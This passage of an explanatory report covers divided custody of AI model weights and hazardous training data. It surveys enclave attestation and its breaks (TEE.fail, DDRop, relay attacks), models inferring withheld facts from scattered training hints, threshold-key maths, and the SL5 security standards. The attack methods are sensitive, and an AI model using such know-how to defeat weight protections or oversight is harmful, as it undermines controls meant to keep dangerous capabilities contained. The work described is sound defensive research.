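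The transforms hide much less. A thief who sees only one table after a random orthogonal transform can't tell which orthogonal matrix the custodians used, because all are equally likely. But the thief also has the neighbouring block, and can test a guess by joining the two blocks and checking how well the model predicts ordinary text. Only the correct connecting matrix, or one close to it, will work well. Each block also still contains everything its layers learned, because the transforms change only how it connects to the others.

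So the protection depends on how much work it takes to find the bridge, and nobody has proved a minimum for that work. The 60 per cent figure is what one kind of training required in one experiment, and a better attack would lower it. Long and colleagues ran their tests on a single machine that simulated the network, so they didn't examine what a participant might learn from delays or other side effects on real hardware.

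They warn that splitting a model this way could make it harder to control, because if nobody has the complete weights, nobody can inspect them or disable the model, and people could run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model and enforce rules on its use. Any custodian can still stop the model by withdrawing when five custodians run a single pipeline, but no small group can do so when thousands of volunteers hold spare copies of every block.

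### Releasing the key to a sealed machine

The other approach lets the complete weights exist, but only inside an enclave. Unlike the small enclaves on customers' devices, the sealed region on a server can now include a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a real one) and several GPUs. The custodians can use this as follows:

1. They store the encrypted weights and divide the key with Shamir's scheme.
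2. They agree on a program to run the model, check that it can't export the weights, and record its fingerprint.
3. A server starts the program in an enclave. The hardware signs a statement of which code it has loaded, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. This is called attestation.
4. Each custodian checks the signature and the fingerprint, then encrypts its share so that only the enclave can read it.
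5. When three of the five shares have arrived, the enclave reconstructs the key and decrypts the weights.
6. At the end of the session, the enclave erases the key and the weights. The next session needs three custodians again.

Sealed hardware can run models with very little loss of speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares performance with and without protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The protection combined Intel's TDX, which seals a virtual machine, with Nvidia's equivalent for GPUs. A mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four GPUs and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Training took 10 to 13 per cent longer.

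The GPUs calculate as fast as before, but the server has to encrypt everything that passes between them and the processor. Each command to a GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer. Software that sends the commands for each token one by one ran 35 to 39 per cent slower on a single GPU. Bundling the commands, along with some other fixes, reduced the slowdown to less than 1 per cent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that requests on Nvidia's older H100 took about 21 per cent longer with Mistral-7B and 27 to 30 per cent longer with Qwen3-30B. All of these slowdowns are far smaller than the thousandfold slowdown of computing on shares.

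Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, tested only speed on a single server and assumed the security held. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight hold about 1.5 terabytes. The 2-terabyte model would therefore have to run at lower precision or across two servers, and Asad and Grunseid expect protected traffic between servers to be harder to speed up.

### A $159 circuit board

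*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on server enclaves that researchers disclosed in October 2025. They used second-hand equipment to build an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot, for under $1,000. Server enclaves encrypt what they write to memory, but the same data written to the same location always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers recovered the key that certifies the machine's attestations by watching for repeated patterns while an Intel processor produced a signature.

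With that key, they could sign a false attestation for any computer. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another machine as their own, and ran a language model service with no protection while the checks still passed. If this happened to the custodians, all five could follow the procedure perfectly and still send their shares to an ordinary computer whose owner can read the weights.

Something very similar had already happened in a test. A month earlier, other researchers had disclosed WireTap, an attack on an older generation of Intel servers. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network, which then sent them its secret seed.

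The chip makers don't plan to fix this. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are outside what its enclaves are meant to resist. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia has acknowledged the findings, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale, can't change how existing chips encrypt memory.

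*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an attack that needs $159 worth of parts. Its interposer makes the memory ignore certain writes, so the old data stays in place. The processor can tell that the data is properly encrypted but not that it is out of date. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to replace the recorded fingerprint of their own program with that of a trusted one, and the hardware then signed the false record. Intel's stricter memory protection mode doesn't stop this forgery. Under the default mode, the researchers could also copy another virtual machine's memory in readable form without leaving any sign of tampering in its attestation.

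A DDRop attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the board. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the attacker could be a technician, a supplier who tampers with hardware before delivery, or a government that demands access. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team is publishing the board designs and the attack code, so others won't need much expertise to repeat it.

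Some recent attacks don't require physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves. An attacker who controls the server redirects the security processor's reads and writes to another device during start-up. The start-up checks pass even though important memory protections are missing, so the attacker can then read the enclave's memory or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* describes another such attack on AMD chips, which recovers data that an enclave has left in the processor's fast internal memory.

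Attestation can also fail when the chip works correctly. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker can relay a genuine enclave's attestation while diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A custodian might therefore verify a genuine enclave but encrypt its share for the compromised machine.

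### Where the trust has moved

The custodians still decide when a session starts, but during the session they depend on the chip makers, the people who wrote the program and anyone who can get near the server.

Custodians can't check the chips for themselves. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to piece together how Nvidia's GPU protection works before they could test it, because it has proprietary components and undocumented functions. The manufacturer's signing keys also matter more than any custodian's share, since someone who could misuse them could make any computer look like a genuine enclave.

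Physical access is the more urgent problem. Chuang and colleagues observe that manufacturers designed server enclaves for data centres whose operators keep intruders out, but many customers use them to avoid trusting the operator. Custodians would also be using an enclave this way if they released the key to a server in the developer's building. The developer's staff could install an interposer in minutes without the custodians detecting it.

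Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where a machine is, or accepting only particular processors in places known to be secure. This is much easier for custodians than for an open network, because custodians need only a few servers. They could buy the machines themselves, inspect the memory slots, record each processor's identity and guard the room jointly. Attestation would then be a useful second check, for instance against someone loading the wrong program by mistake. But if anyone could enter the room alone, the threshold would in effect drop to one person.

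The custodians could also combine the two approaches by running a pipeline with each block in an enclave on its custodian's premises. A single successful attack on an enclave would then expose only part of the weights, and outsiders could no longer read a block straight off a custodian's disk. The enclaves would probably add much less delay than the network between custodians. However, a custodian with enough skill could read its own block using a $159 board, so against a coalition of custodians this is not much stronger than an ordinary pipeline.

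## What is protected when training data are split instead of weights?

Guarding a model's weights does not stop someone with the right data from training the dangerous capability into another model. O'Brien and colleagues expected good training text to be the bottleneck for anyone retraining a filtered model, so a developer might want to divide the hazardous data among custodians too.

### Records and documents

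Confidentiality constraints apply directly to training data in a table. A virology laboratory might keep the genetic sequence of each virus variant in one column and measurements of how well it spreads in another. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of restriction for such data, numbered 0 to 4, in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. Plain sequences of viruses that infect humans are at level 1, but sequences annotated with what they do are at level 3 or 4. The link between a sequence and its effects is sensitive, much like the link between a patient's name and illness.

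Free text has no columns. Suppose a toymaker wants to hide which of its four new toys comes out when. Competitors may learn what the toys are, or when the launches are, so the association constraint is {toy, launch date}. One custodian gets the design notes and another gets the event bookings:

| Code name | Design notes | Event bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | Must float for an hour | Swimming pool, 14 May |
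| Magpie | Should glide ten metres | Sports hall, 2 June |
| Wren | Must glow for six hours | Planetarium, 9 September |
| Robin | Needs a louder drum | Concert hall, 20 October |

Neither custodian alone can match the toys with the dates, but anyone with both sets can, because the code names appear in both. If the company deleted the code names, there would be 24 ways to pair the four notes with the four bookings. A reader would still find the right pairing at once from clues such as a toy that floats and a booking at a swimming pool.

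The pool is a data dependency because the venue partly reveals the toy. In a table, the owner can write down a dependency between two columns once, and it covers every row. In a collection of documents, each pair of documents may have a different dependency, and a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. Some hints also become clear only when a reader combines three or more documents.

In a policy memo, Judd (2026) proposes a standard vocabulary for labeling biological datasets, which would let software read datasets from different repositories in the same way. An owner could then write one constraint that covers all of them. However, the same labels would make it easier for anyone with access to two repositories to join their contents.

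### Inference from scattered hints

If the toymaker gives both document sets to a developer and the developer trains one model on them, the model learns from both sides of every association. A user might then ask the model which toy comes out in May and get the right answer, although no single document contains that answer.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 further on distances between five unnamed cities and well-known places at least 2,000 kilometres away. One accurate distance only places a city somewhere on a circle, and it usually takes three to locate it. The researchers made the distances slightly wrong on purpose and put only one in each training example. After about 5,000 examples per city, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time. When asked to pick the city's local food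 from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it also gave the right answer a 57 per cent probability on average.

They ran five tasks of this kind:

| What the training examples contained | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from an unnamed city | The city | 56% correct with GPT-3.5 |
| Single coin flips | Whether the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities revealed which coin they had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
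| Inputs and outputs of an unnamed function | Its definition | Success with most simple functions, difficulty with more complex ones |
| Outputs of two functions, with no names at all | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | The hidden values | 80% average probability on the correct value with GPT-3.5 |

Telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples. GPT-3.5 did worse when it received up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when it was trained on them. Treutlein and colleagues therefore think the models worked out the hidden facts during training, not when asked.

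They considered it unlikely that the models of 2024 could piece together dangerous knowledge in this way, because real hints would be scattered among much irrelevant text and the inferences would be much more complex. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and current models are far more capable than either. The tests also did not let the models write out their reasoning, which an ordinary user can ask for. The success rates therefore probably underestimate what today's models can infer.

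The hints may not even have to be in the same round of training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that language models can use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about examples they see later. A model that learned from the toymaker's design notes in its original training might make the connection when somebody else trains it further on the bookings.

A model trained on only one of the two sides can sometimes infer part of the other. Evo 2 is a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, and it did poorly on tasks involving them. After some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on the sequences of such viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. The proposed scheme protects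 data on immune escape at level 3, but plain sequences only at level 1.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will do. They say their levels will need revision if models can generalise well enough from a few kinds of data. In database terms, some of the measurements can be derived from the sequences, so they belong to the sequences' closure. Without a list of dependencies, an owner can't compute that closure and can only train a model on each fragment and test what the model can do.

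### Training without pooling the data

Developers can train a model on data from several owners without collecting the data in one place. In federated learning, a server sends the current weights to every participant. Each participant uses its own data to calculate how the weights should change and sends this update back. The server adds up the updates, changes the weights and begins another round. Google uses federated learning to improve next-word prediction on Android phones, according to Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *NOMAI*.

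An update can reveal a lot about the data it was computed from, so participants may want to hide their updates from the server. With secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the updates. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 4, 7 and 2, and again work modulo 17. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 5, A and C on 11, and B and C on 3.

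| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 5 + 11 | 20 = 3 |
| B | 7 | − 5 + 3 | 5 |
| C | 2 | − 11 − 3 | −12 = 5 |

The server adds 3, 5 and 5 to get 13, which is the sum of the true updates because the masks cancel. If C disconnects before sending anything, the masks that A and B share with C don't cancel, and the server gets 8 instead of 11, the sum of A's and B's true updates. Flamingo, a system that Sun and colleagues describe, uses a small group of helpers to remove these leftover masks.

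Secure aggregation protects the updates, but every participant still receives the full weights in every round, so a developer who trained a secret frontier model this way would give each data owner a copy. Participants also depend on the server to send everyone the same weights. Sun and colleagues cite an attack in which a dishonest server sends different weights to different participants and can then recover one participant's update from the sum.

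NOMAI also hides the weights from the participants, by training on secret shares:

1. Each user divides their data into Shamir shares for the members of one randomly chosen committee of users.
2. The server divides the current weights into shares for every committee.
3. Each committee uses multi-party computation to calculate an update from its users' data.
4. The committees combine their results, and the server learns only the total.

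Sun and colleagues use 2,300 committees of 43 people for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, assuming that 1 per cent of 100,000 users are dishonest. Each polynomial carries ten secrets, which saves work but means that protection is lost gradually as more members pool their shares, as in a ramp scheme. Twelve members who pool their shares learn nothing, while 22 can recover all the secrets, including the weights. The chance that any committee has more than 12 dishonest members is at most one in a trillion. If a quarter of users were dishonest, the committees would need 341 members, and each member's computing time per round would rise from 0.28 to 11.7 seconds.

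NOMAI is fast for multi-party computation. With a million users, each committee member needed about 2 seconds of computing for a round of training a network with 1.07 million parameters. Sun and colleagues estimated the equivalent at 86 hours for one earlier system and six years for another. They measured the work of individual machines instead of deploying the system to a million people. In a separate simulation with a single committee of 11, NOMAI's networks correctly classified 92 per cent of handwritten digits and 52 per cent of the photographs in a standard ten-category test.

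NOMAI is still far too slow to train a frontier model. In tests with 100,000 users, a network with 1.07 million parameters took 1.7 seconds per round, and the largest network, with 1.68 million, took 79 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need between 19 days and a year and a half per round, and training takes many rounds. The server also keeps a complete copy of the weights, so NOMAI protects them from the data owners but not from a thief who breaks into the developer's systems.

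### Modules that owners can withdraw

Developers of language models have seldom used federated learning. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, attribute this to the high cost of keeping participants in step and to worse results. Their own method lets each owner train separately, in the following way:

1. A developer trains a model on public data and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert to every layer, starting from a copy of the public one, and trains only these new experts and the numbers that tell the router when to use them. Everything from the public model stays fixed.
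3. The owners hand over their finished experts, which the developer combines into one mixture-of-experts model.

Each owner trains a module alongside the same fixed public model, so the modules work together without being trained together. Removing a module removes everything the model learned from that owner's data.

Shi and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. They added seven modules, each trained on 50 billion tokens of material such as news, code or academic papers. The combined model had 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active at a time, and raised the average score on 31 tests from 42.4 to 52.4. Most of the datasets were stand-ins for private ones, so the experiment didn't involve real owners with conflicting interests.

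Keeping the data apart lowered performance somewhat. In a smaller version with three modules, the combined model scored 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the pooled data with twice as much computing. With equal computing, the pooled-data model was trained on only half as much data and scored 46.3.

A module can also reveal some of its training text. Shi and colleagues gave the combined model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths dataset and generated ten continuations per document. The model reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents almost exactly, compared with 1.6 per cent for a model trained further on the maths data alone. A model that had not been trained on the data reproduced 0.1 per cent, presumably because some texts are easy to predict. For private data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds noise during training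 to limit how much any one record can affect the weights.

Whether owners can withdraw their data depends on who has the modules. A company that hosts the model can remove a module at any time, but it can't remove a copy that somebody has already downloaded. An owner who wants to keep control would have to encrypt the module and could divide the key among custodians, as with the detachable virology module described earlier.

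The methods differ in who can see what:

| Method | Who sees an owner's data | Who sees an owner's updates | Who has the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Federated learning | Only the owner | The server | The server and all participants |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Only the owner | Nobody else; the server sees the sum | The server and all participants |
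| NOMAI | Only the owner, unless too many committee members collude | Nobody else; the server sees the sum | The server, unless too many committee members collude |
| FlexOlmo | Only the owner | Nobody else; the owner hands over a finished module | Anyone who receives the public model and the modules |

None of these methods enforces an association constraint inside the finished model. In federated learning, the toymaker's two custodians could keep their documents private while one model learns about both the toys and the dates from their updates. FlexOlmo at least makes it possible to attach only one of the two modules for a given user. With both attached, the model might connect the toys with the dates, since Shi and colleagues found that combining modules improved results on some tests where no single module had helped.

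A hospital that splits a table by columns faces another difficulty, because federated learning assumes that each participant has complete records from which to compute an update. If one custodian has the patients' names and another has their illnesses, neither can compute an update that depends on both. They would have to match their rows, which the split is meant to prevent, or use multi-party computation.

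### Tiered access to hazardous data

For the most dangerous biological data, recent proposals rely on controlling who may use the data and where. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for restricting certain datasets in much the same way as health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues describe the five levels as follows, with each level adding to the controls below it:

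| Level | Examples of data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Most biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, access logs, download limits |
| 2 | Which hosts a virus can infect, for families that could cause pandemics in animals | Identity checks, hardware keys, watermarks |
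| 3 | How well a virus spreads or evades immunity, for families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, work only in a secure research environment |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, stricter monitoring |

The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* puts the share of biological data that would face additional restrictions at about 1 per cent.

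In a secure research environment, approved researchers bring their programs to the data, and staff check the results before anything leaves. Services such as OpenSAFELY already do this with English health records, though not for training large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid researchers from taking out the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data. This is sensible, because someone with those weights would have much of what made the data dangerous. But even if custodians have split the key to the stored files, the complete data are readable inside the environment while it runs. Bloomfield and colleagues think that durably hiding data from the people who work with the data is an unsolved problem and may be impossible.

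Such controls would also make it less risky to release filtered models openly, since outsiders would find it harder to restore what the developer left out. The proposal covers only new data because the controls can't protect data that has already been published. Outsiders can use published data to restore what was filtered out, as Bloomfield's co-authors did with Evo 2.

Researchers who need the data have reason to worry about delays. Bloomfield and colleagues point to the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of research, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines, appeals to a neutral body, and a Pathogen Data Board that writes rules clear enough for scientists to apply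 without much debate. Secure environments with enough computing power for AI would be expensive, so they ask Congress to fund one that small laboratories can use.

How much data to restrict is also unsettled. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological risks, supports tiered access but considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough. Wider controls would leave a model less related data from which to infer what was withheld, but they would affect many more scientists. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions a model should refuse, recommends opening some sensitive material to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them, but adds that nobody has yet systematically deployed the identity checks this would require for AI.

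Restricting access to data can also encourage laboratories to share it. *Methods for safely sharing dual-use genetic data* explains that researchers need pathogen genomes to trace outbreaks and develop countermeasures, but that laboratories may withhold the genomes for fear of misuse. A laboratory that would never post a dataset publicly might put it in a secure environment.

Speed matters most at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, examines early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories were measuring how its spike protein attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech used such results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposed scheme might have placed much of this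 work at level 3 or 4.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how large the COVID-19 outbreak would become, so a panel would have had to decide before the danger was clear. The post describes the framework as thoughtful and recommends only an exception that works without lengthy deliberation. Such an exception would also be permanent in practice, because anyone could keep the data released during an outbreak and train a model on them years later.

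## Who could hold the shares, and how do such arrangements fail?

When an owner divides a key among custodians, a thief may collect enough shares to rebuild it, or the custodians may lose so many that nobody can. Raising the threshold makes the key harder to steal but more likely to be lost.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that in a given year each of five custodians has a 5 per cent chance of having its share stolen and a 5 per cent chance of losing it, and that all these events are independent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that a thief gets at least three shares is

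10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12 per cent. The key is gone for good if at least three shares disappear, since that leaves only two, so the chance of loss is also 0.12 per cent. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the thief needs every share, and the chance falls to 0.05⁵, about 0.00003 per cent. But now a single lost share destroys the key, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent.

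| Threshold | Chance of theft | Chance of loss | Refusals needed to block use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% | 1 |

The best threshold depends on how bad theft would be compared with loss. An owner can pay to retrain a lost model, but nobody can recall stolen weights. On these figures, 4-of-5 becomes better than 3-of-5 once theft is about 19 times as bad as loss, and 5-of-5 becomes the best choice only once theft is about 7,000 times as bad.

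Adding custodians reduces both risks. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the risks of theft and loss are each about 0.003 per cent, but the owner has four more organisations to vet and coordinate.

### Custodians who fail together

This calculation assumes that the custodians' risks are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose one fifth of each custodian's 5 per cent risk of theft comes from a flaw in storage software that all five use. Each custodian's risk is still 5 per cent, but a thief now has a 1 per cent chance of getting all five shares at once. The risk under 3-of-5 rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 per cent. Under 5-of-5 it is still 1 per cent, so raising the threshold gives almost no protection against a shared flaw.

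Custodians can depend on the same cloud provider, chip maker or government, as well as the same software. With a 3-of-5 rule, no more than two custodians should share any such dependency. If both are compromised, the thief is still one share short, and if both lose their shares, the other three can still restore the key. The owner therefore needs at least three software suppliers and custodians in at least three countries. This separation is hard to maintain once the model is running, because custodians who release their key shares to an enclave all depend on the same few chip makers.

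*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to network links. The draft standard is for AI companies that want to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It requires every link between facilities to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one supplier's device exposes nothing by itself. The official US guidance reproduced in the draft cautions that more variety means more complexity, which can lead to mistakes, and this applies to custodians too.

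### The keys to the internet's root zone

The best-known working example of divided custody protects the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can check the answers. They verify each signing key using the one above it, up to a single key for the root zone. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages this root key, describes it as the global trust anchor for DNSSEC in its *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026).

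Four times a year, ICANN's staff and volunteers from the technical community meet to use it. Ondřej Filip, one of the volunteers, gives the two sites as Culpeper, near Washington, and El Segundo, near Los Angeles. Each has its own group of seven volunteers, called Crypto Officers. Stackscale, a hosting company, describes the roles in the ceremony, which works roughly like this:

1. Two safe controllers open the safes in the ceremony room. One safe contains deposit boxes with smart cards in them.
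2. At least three Crypto Officers open their boxes. Every box needs two keys, one from the officer and one from the ceremony administrator.
3. Three of the seven cards activate a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the root key.
4. The module signs the keys that will be in everyday use during a later quarter.

The module never connects to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). If the normal route fails, five of a separate group of seven volunteers can help recover master material, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. The lower threshold of three suits a routine task that must go ahead even if someone misses a flight, while the threshold of five suits a rare and dangerous task. With the 5 per cent risks used above, a 3-of-7 rule would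 become unusable about six times in a million, and a 5-of-7 rule about four times in a thousand.

Custodians of a model could copy much of this. A Crypto Officer's key opens a box inside a guarded building, so it is of little use to a thief who takes it from the officer's home. The volunteers also come from many countries, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists current holders and backups from Trinidad and Tobago, Morocco, Palestine and Taiwan. But both buildings are in the United States, so the hardware is within reach of a single government.

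The root key is also much easier to manage than a model. The module signs without releasing the key, and it can sign months ahead. According to *DNSSEC Information*, the ceremony scheduled for 12 November 2026 was for the first quarter of 2027. Custodians can't prepare a model's answers in advance like this. ICANN can also replace the root key, but custodians have no such remedy if a thief copies a model's weights. A replacement was already under way when one of the officers described the 57th ceremony for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America, and about 90 per cent of the servers that check signatures had accepted the new key.

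### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, required all three of its election trustees to take part in decrypting the result of its 2025 election. Members voted online from 17 October to 16 November 2025, according to ThreatCluster's *IACR Election Nullified Due to Lost Decryption Key*. They were filling seven positions, according to heise online's *WTF*. The voting system, Helios, encrypted the votes, and each trustee held part of the key material.

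One of the trustees lost his private key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said it was technically impossible to obtain the outcome, in an announcement that Peter Gutmann (2025) reproduced in *When your security is too secure*. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, named the trustee as Moti Yung. Yung co-invented proactive secret sharing, the method for refreshing shares described earlier, so lack of expertise was hardly the cause.

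The association had to hold the election again. Graham Turner reported for the technology site DIGIT that Yung resigned, that Michel Abdalla would replace him for the rerun, and that the association would adopt a 2-of-3 threshold and give trustees clearer written procedures.

If each key has a 5 per cent chance of being lost, a 3-of-3 rule fails 14 per cent of the time and a 2-of-3 rule only 0.7 per cent. The association's new 2-of-3 rule weakens secrecy somewhat, because two trustees can now collude to read individual votes. It had required all three to prevent this.

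If custodians lost the key to a frontier model, they would have to pay for another training run, unless the developer had secretly kept a copy. That is a greater loss than a failed election, which causes a month's delay and some embarrassment.

### What security standards ask for

RAND's report on securing weights defines five security levels, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The rules on keys and copies become stricter at each level:

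- At SL2, the company encrypts the weights, keeps every key in a key management system and monitors copies on its network.
- At SL3, it stores the weights in a few centrally managed places. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy, and no more than 20 people may be able to make one. No outside service has access.
- At SL4, third parties may never have access to the weights or to the protected machines that hold them.
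- At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone, and there is no back-up route to a lost key. Whatever that key encrypted is lost forever.

The last rule makes the choice of threshold more important. A company that follows it under a 5-of-5 split would accept the 23 per cent risk of losing the weights, with no way to recover them.

The draft SL5 standard requires dual authorisation (approval by two authorised people), especially for operations involving the most sensitive models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one approver must have the highest of five internal clearances. A company can enforce dual authorisation with ordinary approval software or with "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms", which would include a 2-of-2 split of a key between two employees. The draft also requires hardware-protected storage for keys and confines each working copy of the weights to an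 isolated network in a single building. A company may have several such networks but may not connect them directly.

These requirements don't include splitting the weights, or the key to them, among separate organisations. The people who approve an operation can all work for the same company, and the draft uses "custodian" for an employee with the highest clearance. Some of RAND's rules would restrict such a split. The ban on third-party access at SL4 seems to prevent an outside custodian from holding readable layers, though not a random-looking share. At the same level, RAND wants the key to the weights to be generated inside an enclave and stored only there, which rules out dividing that key among five institutions. The custodians could instead hold credentials that activate the sealed device, like the root zone's smart cards.

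RAND recommends developing a device for AI similar to the root zone's security module. It would store the weights themselves, answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no way to output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no implementation, and it judged SL5 as a whole impossible at the time.

AI companies disclose only part of how they secure model weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it requires two people to authorise access to model weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, estimated in her talk *Security* that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well below that. She noted that no company states its level publicly, and her estimate may be out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology also says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that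 current best practice falls short of SL5. No frontier developer appears to have announced that an outside organisation holds a share of its weights or keys.

### Proposals for joint custody

The detailed proposals for joint custody come from people who want to build AI on decentralised networks. One is the protocol by Long and colleagues, in which volunteers run blocks of a model that stop fitting together after each transform. Ben Goertzel proposes another in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*. He thinks an open network is probably safer than AI kept inside a large company or government laboratory, but he worries that someone could copy part of the network and retrain it to do harm.

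His system reasons step by step with a logic engine, and he thinks its most valuable part is the one that chooses the next step. The network would learn this skill from reasoning in many fields and store it only as secret shares. For each protected step, a group of participants would use multi-party computation on their shares and reveal only the chosen action, such as which premise to look up. All other work would run at normal speed on ordinary machines, which avoids most of the slowdown of running a whole model on shares.

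Goertzel states the goal as a condition much like the constraint on capabilities used for fragments. If θ is the level at which a system becomes catastrophically dangerous, then

what a thief can extract or rebuild on a given budget < θ < what the whole network can do.

He would also vary the threshold with the task. A harmless query might need no approval, while a dangerous one would need participants from each relevant field, independent validators and a governing group.

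Goertzel raises many of the objections to his design himself. A thief could register thousands of false participants to make up a quorum. A single debugging log that contains the controller in readable form could undo the protection. Someone who watched the controller's outputs for long enough could imitate it, and the protection does not yet work in a young network, which has not learned enough. A legitimate group could also agree to a harmful request. The design also has the problem that ruined the IACR's election. Goertzel wants the reasoning to fail when the right participants are absent, so participants can stop it by leaving. He has worked out only part of the mathematics, and his design is for a different kind of system from today's language models.

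RAND instead advises keeping all copies in a few closely watched places. This is a strong argument against giving many people readable parts of a model, but a weaker one against secret shares, because a share from one badly guarded place is useless by itself.

There seems to be no comparably detailed plan for companies or states to hold shares of one model. Rival AI companies would be competent custodians with a motive to watch one another, but they also have the most to gain from obtaining the weights, and they have the computing power to use them immediately. Governments can defend a share better than most companies can. The SL5 draft suggests that companies may need government help to vet staff, but it does not propose making governments custodians. A government could compel any custodian on its territory to hand over a share. Universities and testing institutes have less use for a stolen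 model but would probably be easier to break into.

An owner could mix different kinds of custodians, for instance two companies, two government institutes from different countries and one independent body. No single group would then hold the three shares needed to use the model. The two companies would still need only one more share, so the arrangement depends heavily on the independence of the other three custodians.

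### Emergencies and deadlock

Getting several approvals takes time. The US guidance in the SL5 draft tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when public safety needs an immediate response. If hackers were shutting down hospitals and only the divided model could find the flaw they were using, three custodians in different time zones would have to check the request and release their shares that night.

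Custodians can keep staff on call or approve certain emergency uses in advance. A master key for emergencies would be faster, but a thief would need only that key, so the 3-of-5 rule would in effect become 1-of-1. RAND's highest security level forbids such alternative routes and prioritizes security over availability.

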